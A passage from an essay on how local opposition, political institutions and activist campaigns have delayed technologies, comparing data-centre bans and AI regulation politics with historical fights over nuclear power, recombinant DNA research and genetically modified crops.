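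So far, these votes and bans have stopped very little construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. Companies expect to bring about 16 times as much, 38 gigawatts, into service by 2027. One reason is that state law often protects projects that already have approval. Another may be that many of the bans cover places where nobody was about to build. The count leaves out projects that companies never proposed because they expected opposition, so it probably understates the effect.

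The future effect could be much larger. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors the morning after the election that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States. If moratoria held up that 45% for six months, new capacity would arrive 2.7 months late on average (0.45 × 6). The delay would be shorter if companies built elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that Google has already announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, but it does not show that Google chose Malaysia because of American voters.

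Local opponents and people who fear an AI catastrophe want different things. Many residents would accept a quiet data centre that used little water and whose owner paid for its power, even if a company trained a dangerous model inside it. Moving a noisy one to another state would also help its neighbours without making the model any safer. Moving it abroad might be worse for people worried about AI risk, because American regulators would have less control over it. The Center for AI Safety adds that developers can improve models with better algorithms, without building more data centres, and that dangerous systems may arrive before a shortage of data centres slows anyone down.

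Residents who oppose data centres and people worried about catastrophe can still help each other. More computing power is one of the main ways to make models more capable, so a long enough delay in building data centres would slow AI down, whatever the residents' reasons. Anger about data centres also helps to elect politicians who want to go further. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan after speaking out against data centres, has called for a ban on superintelligence. But AI companies can buy off much of the local opposition by paying for power lines or lowering bills. Similarly, they complied with the Gender Shades audit because repairing the software cost them little. If companies satisfy residents in this way, people worried about catastrophe will lose most of their allies.

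### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle introduced the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 to explain why some regulations succeed. His example was laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also enriched the bootleggers. This could happen without anyone lying or the two groups speaking to each other.

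Andreessen applied this to AI in his 2023 essay for a16z. His main example of the result is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but by his account the big banks took over the process and are now much larger. He expects AI regulation to protect a few leading companies from competition in the same way.

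Critics of AI run Public First, and Anthropic, a frontier company, gave it about half of its money. Anthropic could plausibly gain from regulation, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. Suppose a safety law costs every large developer $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. At that rate, the law would cost it about 0.06% of its annual revenue, while a developer just above the $500 million threshold in California's law would pay about 4%. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for safety may help it win customers.

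But other facts fit the theory badly. The state laws exempt smaller developers from the main requirements, and a company trying to keep out newcomers would normally want the opposite. Anthropic would have to obey the same rules as its rivals, including any that let the government block an unsafe model. Most voters wanted AI regulated, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic created the demand for regulation.

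Data centres show why benefiting from a rule is poor evidence of having backed it. The National Law Review expects local restrictions to let owners of existing data centres charge higher rents, because they will face fewer new competitors. These owners are bootleggers by Yandle's definition, but there is no sign that they paid for the ballot measures. One group that opposes data centres estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 trying to defeat the measures.

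Andreessen's suspicion also applies to his own side. He invests in AI companies and has given $25 million to Leading the Future, a network that wants lighter rules for them. The network argues that its policies would create jobs and help America stay ahead of China. Many people who own no AI shares sincerely believe this, and they are the Baptists in its campaign. Andreessen accepts that identifying people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments must be judged on their merits.

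A better test would be a case where a company and the critics it funds want different laws. This could happen with a bill like Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would have overridden parts of state law. If Public First defends state laws against a bill that Anthropic supports, that will be good evidence of its independence, but Andreessen's theory will look much stronger if it drops the issue.

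Anthropic's support also has a drawback for the critics. It lets opponents describe a campaign for regulation as one AI company's fight with another, as Lasher did in his victory speech. Without Anthropic, Public First would have been much smaller, and Bores might have had several million dollars less to answer the attacks on him. The local campaigns against data centres had no such patron, so their opponents could not dismiss them as a front for one.

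## Critics of nuclear power and genetic engineering

France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Germany shut down its last three in April 2023. American farmers grow genetically modified crops on more than 70 million hectares, and European farmers on only about 0.1 million. These differences arose among rich countries with access to the same science. Critics fought nuclear power and genetic engineering on both sides of the Atlantic, and enough time has passed to see what companies and governments gave up. It is harder to tell how much of that the critics caused, because interest rates, weak demand and accidents often had the same effect.

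### Nuclear power in four countries

Anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, West Germany and the United States had similar aims in the 1970s but got very different results. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, traced the difference to political institutions. He compared how easily outsiders could get their demands into policymaking and how well governments could carry out their policies. France was closed to outsiders and good at carrying out its plans. Sweden was just as effective but more open. The American system was open but divided power so widely that a plan could easily stall. West Germany's was fairly closed but easy to obstruct.

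Opponents who can't change a policy may still block it if carrying it out depends on many courts, agencies and regional governments. West German and American critics could therefore stop reactors without persuading their governments, while French critics could neither persuade their government nor stop reactors. Kitschelt also considered the explanation that governments protect nuclear power more where private energy companies are weak. This fits France and the United States but not West Germany and Sweden, which had weak energy industries like France's yet retreated from an all-out commitment to nuclear power.

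Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* extended the comparison to 18 countries, up to the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Kolb, who worked for a foundation connected with protest movements, estimated the share of each country's planned reactors that never entered service or that critics forced to close. He also scored each movement's strength, the number of ways outsiders could intervene (such as through strong courts, regional governments and referendums), and how much political parties disagreed about nuclear power.

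| Country | Strength of movement (0–8) | Points of access (0–12) | Division among parties (0–3) | Planned reactors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Sweden | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7.6% |
| West Germany | 8 | 8 | 2 | 34% |
| United States | 7 | 8 | 2 | 40% |

France had one of the two strongest anti-nuclear movements, but it achieved almost nothing. In July 1977, between 40,000 and 60,000 people protested at Creys-Malville, the site of a new type of reactor. The protest ended in violence, the movement lost much of its credibility, and the government kept its policy. Across all 18 countries, Kolb found that the share of reactors stopped was strongly linked to division among the parties but had no statistically significant link to a movement's strength. Points of access mattered only when he left out the four countries where critics were trying to keep nuclear power from starting.

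The finding about parties is weaker than it looks. Kolb gave his top score to countries where a major party opposed new reactors or wanted to abandon nuclear power, and in a democracy that is already a long way towards not building them. Some politicians may also have turned against reactors because they had become expensive.

Sweden doesn't fit the pattern, since its parties were deeply divided but it gave up only about one planned reactor in 13. After a referendum in 1980, the Swedish parliament decided to close every reactor by 2010, but it let the utilities finish the ones they were building. Later parliaments dropped the deadline. Swedish critics had won a promise to close reactors decades later, which was much easier for politicians than cancelling a half-built plant.

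Kolb and Kitschelt also disagree about which countries had open political systems. Kolb counts formal points of access, and ranks Sweden as almost as closed as France and West Germany as no less open than the United States. Kitschelt looks at how readily a political system absorbs new demands, and classifies Sweden as open and West Germany as closed. If two researchers can classify half the cases in opposite ways and both explain the results, the theory is fairly easy to fit to the evidence. In *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, a comparison of the American, French and West German movements, Rucht considers the idea of political opportunity too simplistic.

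### Separating protest from economics

Kolb's percentages count planned reactors that utilities abandoned for almost any reason, so they include cancellations that critics didn't cause. They are also inconsistent. Kolb gives France zero, although President François Mitterrand's government cancelled the reactors planned at Plogoff in Brittany in 1981, after fierce local resistance. The government also trimmed the rest of the programme because it expected surplus capacity.

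The size of the shortfall also depends on which forecast is used. By 1988 West Germany had about as much nuclear capacity as a 1974 forecast had predicted, but it later fell 32% short of a more ambitious forecast from 1977. West German critics therefore mostly stopped an expansion that the government had decided on after the 1973 oil crisis. American capacity fell 57% short of the 1974 forecast, but only 13% short of one made in 1982, when forecasters already knew about many of the cancellations.

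American utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and after 1978 they ordered no more for about three decades. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 came too late to have caused the collapse in orders, though it led to new safety requirements that made unfinished reactors more expensive. Slower growth in electricity demand fits the dates better. Before the oil crisis, American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year, enough to double in ten years. Over the next decade it grew less than half as fast, and utilities found that they had ordered more reactors than they needed.

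Kolb accepts that economic considerations led American utilities to abandon reactors, even half-built ones, but he replies that politics had helped to create those economics. He has a point, because delay and interest rates make each other worse. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a reactor, evenly over *T* years, and pays interest at a rate *r* until it opens. Leaving inflation aside, the final bill is

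$1 billion × (eʳᵀ − 1) / rT

In an invented example, a reactor costs $1.17 billion if construction takes six years and interest is 5%. Extending construction to 12 years adds about $0.2 billion, and raising interest to 12% without the delay adds about $0.3 billion. Together, the two changes add about $1.1 billion. More than half of that increase comes from the combination, so it would not have happened without both the critics' delays and the central bankers' rate increases. American interest rates did go well above 12% around 1980, when many reactors were running late.

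Critics weren't responsible for all the delay, since regulators kept changing their requirements and some utilities managed construction badly. The critics' part is clearest in West Germany. Hundreds of protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in early 1975, and thousands returned after the police cleared it. That March a court in Freiburg withdrew the order that let construction go ahead during a lawsuit. In 1977 courts suspended work on four more plants, including Brokdorf, where the judges asked how they could identify the public interest when politicians disagreed about it.

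These victories were mostly temporary. According to Kitschelt, by 1986 no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. But West German officials began to demand every precaution they could think of so that their permits would survive in court, which made approval take much longer. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* adds that legal requirements for disposing of nuclear waste strengthened the opponents' position. West Germany issued no construction licences for reactors between July 1977 and July 1982.

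Kolb cites an estimate that, without delays from court orders and changes in safety requirements, West German nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead of 14.7. The estimate appeared in a nuclear industry magazine, and the industry had reason to blame the courts. It also doesn't separate the effects of lawsuits from those of regulation. Even so, delay gave utilities time to discover that demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast, and they cancelled plants they might otherwise have finished.

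France went through the same oil crisis as West Germany and also ended up with more capacity than it needed, but it had already built the reactors by the time this became clear. Opponents of nuclear power challenged more than 14 planned French plants between 1975 and 1981 and lost almost every time. France had no atomic energy law setting safety standards that a court could enforce, so most lawsuits could only dispute the procedure. The comparison is imperfect because France had little coal and a single state-owned utility that could borrow with government backing. Still, it suggests that West Germany would not have cancelled so many reactors because of weak demand if nobody had been able to delay them.

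Critics had their most complete victories where nobody had yet built anything. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway planned reactors but never started one. After polls showed strong opposition in 1976, Denmark's prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, declared that nuclear power needed broad public support. Austria went further and finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, but in 1978 voters decided by 50.47% to 49.53% never to switch it on. The governing party had called the referendum expecting to win.

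### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

When genetic engineering began, researchers halted their own work. In 1973 biologists were learning to splice genes from one organism into another. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how an early experiment raised fears that bacteria carrying cancer-causing or drug-resistance genes might escape from a laboratory. The same experiment also encouraged commercial interest from entrepreneurs.

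After a scientific meeting in June 1973, two participants wrote a public letter about the dangers of recombinant DNA, and the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* reports that the committee recommended a moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an advisory body at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and an international conference. The journal *Science* published the committee's appeal on 26 July 1974. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first voluntary one in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it.

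About 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975. After four days the scientists concluded, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict guidelines. The moratorium had lasted seven months. The NIH issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s, and other industrialised countries did much the same. The episode probably delayed the research by two or three years at most.

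The researchers who stopped work were builders, and they had advantages that the signatories of the 2023 pause letter lacked. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, many of them had the same government funder, and hardly anyone was making money from the technology yet. The moratorium was also brief and covered only some experiments. It may have helped the biologists keep control of the rules, since in the late 1970s some members of Congress wanted a new regulatory agency and never got one.

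The biologists had asked how to do the work safely, but many later opponents of genetic engineering didn't want it done at all, so laboratory guidelines could not satisfy them.

### Modified crops in Europe and the United States

European campaigners questioned modified crops throughout the 1980s with little success, because hardly anyone knew what the crops were. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how quickly this changed. The first modified crops reached Europe in March 1996, during the mad cow disease scare, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Neither the disease nor the cloning had anything to do with modified crops, but press coverage of the crops became much more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

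Several governments banned genetically modified crops that the European Union had already approved. Campaigns against food companies led major supermarkets to remove modified ingredients between March 1998 and spring 1999. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new crops, which was enough to stop approvals across the EU for several years. The companies then faced different rules in different countries and began to support common European rules, which turned out to be strict.

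The protests were small. *Go Mobilize* found no demonstrations of tens of thousands of people in this period, but some activists occupied the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto dressed as superheroes, and others undressed at the World Food Summit. The activists also had allies in office, especially in Green parties. The mad cow disease scare probably mattered as much as the campaigners did. A decade of campaigning had achieved little before the scare, but if campaigners hadn't been ready to redirect the public's anger, it might have led only to stricter rules on beef.

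American opponents faced the same companies and won much less. They helped bring about some restraints, such as a requirement that farmers plant strips of unmodified crops to slow the spread of resistant insects. But federal approval opened the whole American market at once, whereas in Europe each national government could cause delays. By the time European opposition peaked, American farmers were already growing modified crops on a large scale and would have resisted a ban. Some people attribute the difference to a more cautious European culture. *Go Mobilize* says culture mattered but its role may be exaggerated.

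### How protest worked inside German drug companies

In the early 1980s German companies and researchers applied for more biotechnology patents per head than Americans did. A decade later a $37 million Hoechst plant stood idle in Frankfurt, and other German companies had moved their production abroad. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) investigated how a protest movement with almost no formal way to influence the companies could have contributed to this change.

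They studied six drug makers that accounted for about 80% of the research-intensive part of the German industry: Bayer, BASF, Hoechst, Schering, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim. They also included the German company Merck in some comparisons. They focused on 1980 to 1990, just before a federal law on genetic engineering took effect, so they could observe protest without the effects of the law. They read 295 newspaper articles and the documents of companies and activists, watched nine hours of television, and interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists.

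The usual explanations for a successful protest didn't apply. Customers didn't organise a boycott, and Germans took foreign-made biotechnology drugs without complaint. Shareholders rejected the activists' resolutions. Labour leaders saw the activists as a threat to jobs, and executives fought them in public and also disagreed with them in private. The 1990 law allowed much of what the activists wanted to ban.

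Protest changed the balance of argument inside the companies. Activists compared genetic engineering to Nazi eugenics and, after Chernobyl, to nuclear power. A former head of research recalled that scientists his company had sent to its American laboratory came back unwilling to work on biotechnology in Germany. Some didn't tell their children what they did, because the children's teachers would criticise it. Executives who liked the technology became less willing to use their influence to support it. Colleagues who already had reasons to oppose it, such as chemists whose skills it might make obsolete, could now cite public hostility as a business risk.

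Protest also made investments less predictable. Boehringer Mannheim needed only a few months to get approval to expand a plant in conservative Bavaria, while Hoechst waited four years or more in Frankfurt. Joschka Fischer, a Green politician, had become environment minister of Hesse, Frankfurt's state, in 1985, and his ministry blocked Hoechst's permits until a new government restored them. One executive told Weber and colleagues that, as a rule of thumb, going 50% over budget on development reduces a drug's total return by 10%, but launching it a year late reduces the return by 30%. Executives could therefore decide against biotechnology on financial grounds, without accepting any of the activists' arguments.

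The calculations depended on what else a company could invest in. A company that also sold chemicals could invest in those instead, and Hoechst's new chief executive began with a very large acquisition in ceramics. Companies that made only drugs regarded biotechnology as their future, so they compared one biotechnology project with another. The boards also differed in background. In the late 1980s, 62% of BASF's board members were chemists or chemical engineers, and only 8% had a medical or pharmaceutical background. Boehringer Ingelheim's board had no chemists, and 65% of its members came from medicine or pharmaceuticals.

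Schering and the two Boehringers launched biotechnology drugs successfully in the 1990s. Bayer, Hoechst, BASF and Merck did less well. For some of them, moving abroad had left scientists in scattered subsidiaries out of touch with headquarters and with one another. The main drug divisions of Bayer and Hoechst cited patents from the rest of their own companies less often than their counterparts at comparable American companies did.

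Weber and colleagues tested whether the successful companies had known more, and found that Bayer and Hoechst held more biotechnology patents than most. Other researchers blame conditions in Germany as a whole. AICGS (2011), an institute for German-American studies, summarises work that points to a shortage of skilled managers, a weak entrepreneurial tradition and the lead American companies already had. These conditions may explain why Germany fell behind, but they applied to all the companies, so they can't easily explain why some did better than others.

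A harder problem is that all four of the less successful companies were diversified, while two of the three successful ones specialised in drugs and the third, Schering, came to do so. Schering was based in Berlin, a centre of protest, but launched new drugs after selling its chemical businesses and buying two American biotechnology companies. A company's structure therefore predicts its success better than exposure to protest does. Large chemical groups might have been bad at biotechnology even without protests. Interviewees also had an incentive to blame their own mistakes on activists.

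The evidence for Hoechst is stronger because it includes a specific decision. In 1988 its board resolved to make future biotechnology investments outside Germany to avoid costly delays and bad publicity. The same year Bayer set up production in Berkeley, California. Its chief executive later called it "illusory" to expect the research to come back after the law had changed. Patients could still buy the drugs, so the activists affected where companies developed the technology, and who led, much more than when it arrived.

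### When critics had large effects

Critics did best when an official body was both able and willing to refuse a permit. West German courts, the ministry in Hesse and European governments could all block a particular reactor, factory or crop. French opponents also had sites to protest at, but no official body there had both the authority and the desire to stop construction.

Even a temporary refusal could do damage, because delay was expensive. Interest built up on the money borrowed to build reactors, and new drugs lost sales and years of patent protection. Delay would have done much less damage to a product that a company could develop cheaply and sell at any time.

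Critics had an easier time when only a few companies controlled the technology, as in the German drug industry. Three companies had about half the market for modified seeds, and a few supermarket chains could keep food made from them off the shelves. But concentration made French nuclear power harder to stop, because the country's one big utility had the state's support. A few companies are easy to pressure only if they depend on customers, investors or officials they could lose.

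Politicians were divided in nearly all the cases where critics succeeded, though Sweden's experience shows that divided politicians may settle for a promise instead of action. Protest can also create the division. West Germany's governing parties began to disagree about nuclear power after the clashes at Brokdorf, and the new Green party was taking votes from them. In France, the main parties were able to turn the issue into a familiar argument over who should own the industry.

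The setbacks to both technologies depended less on visible accidents than one might expect. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, and genetically modified crops had caused no disaster. Mad cow disease affected opinion of the crops much as an accident would have, because it destroyed trust in the people who said food was safe.

Timing mattered too, since Denmark could drop a plan much more easily than France could abandon finished reactors. The availability of substitutes also mattered, since West Germany had coal, European farmers had ordinary seed, and German hospitals could import biotechnology drugs. These cases fit the Mechanize founders' argument about substitutes, but substitutes don't explain why Europe rejected modified crops and America accepted them.

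### Applying these cases to AI

*Go Mobilize* asks whether protests could bring about a US-led pause in AI development. Its author, who has taken part in AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of genetically modified crops and consulted six historians, but spent only about ten more hours on the lessons for AI. The study finds some grounds for optimism. Much of the public was already worried about AI in 2023, small protests drew a lot of press coverage, and European campaigners against modified crops had beaten an industry that probably lobbied harder than AI companies did in 2023. But it concludes that a pause would be hard to achieve soon, mainly because the AI protesters had so few political allies.

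Some of this is out of date. Critics of AI have gained allies, including the sponsors of the congressional bill to ban superintelligence, and there have been alarming accidents involving OpenAI's models. AI companies and their investors have also become major political donors, so the comparison of lobbying no longer favours the critics.

The study also describes other differences between modified crops and AI. Governments didn't treat modified crops as part of an arms race, whereas many American politicians fear losing the AI race to China. European governments could ban a crop without a treaty, but lasting limits on AI might need one. *Go Mobilize* argues that the United States could still impose a temporary pause on its own because of its control over advanced chips. It also argues that pressure on AI companies themselves would probably not work, since they care less about short-term profit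 than seed companies did.

A reader commenting on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a related study, thinks both technologies are misleading analogies for AI. The reader argues that their makers didn't have tens of billions of dollars to spend on lobbying, and that policymakers didn't consider either technology uniquely important to competitiveness. In the reader's view, AI resembles the railways, and critics would need a clear scientific consensus about its dangers before governments treated it like the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. This argument is persuasive for modified crops but less so for nuclear power, which the French government treated as a national priority after the oil crisis. If AI is similar, the French case is discouraging for critics, because France built its reactors despite a strong anti-nuclear movement.

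Critics of AI also have fewer permits to contest. American companies need approval to build a data centre but not to train a model, which is one reason local planning disputes have become important. A company can also train its models far from the people who object to them. Bayer had to build up production in California to get away from German protesters, while an AI company can rent computers in another state or country if enough chips are available there.
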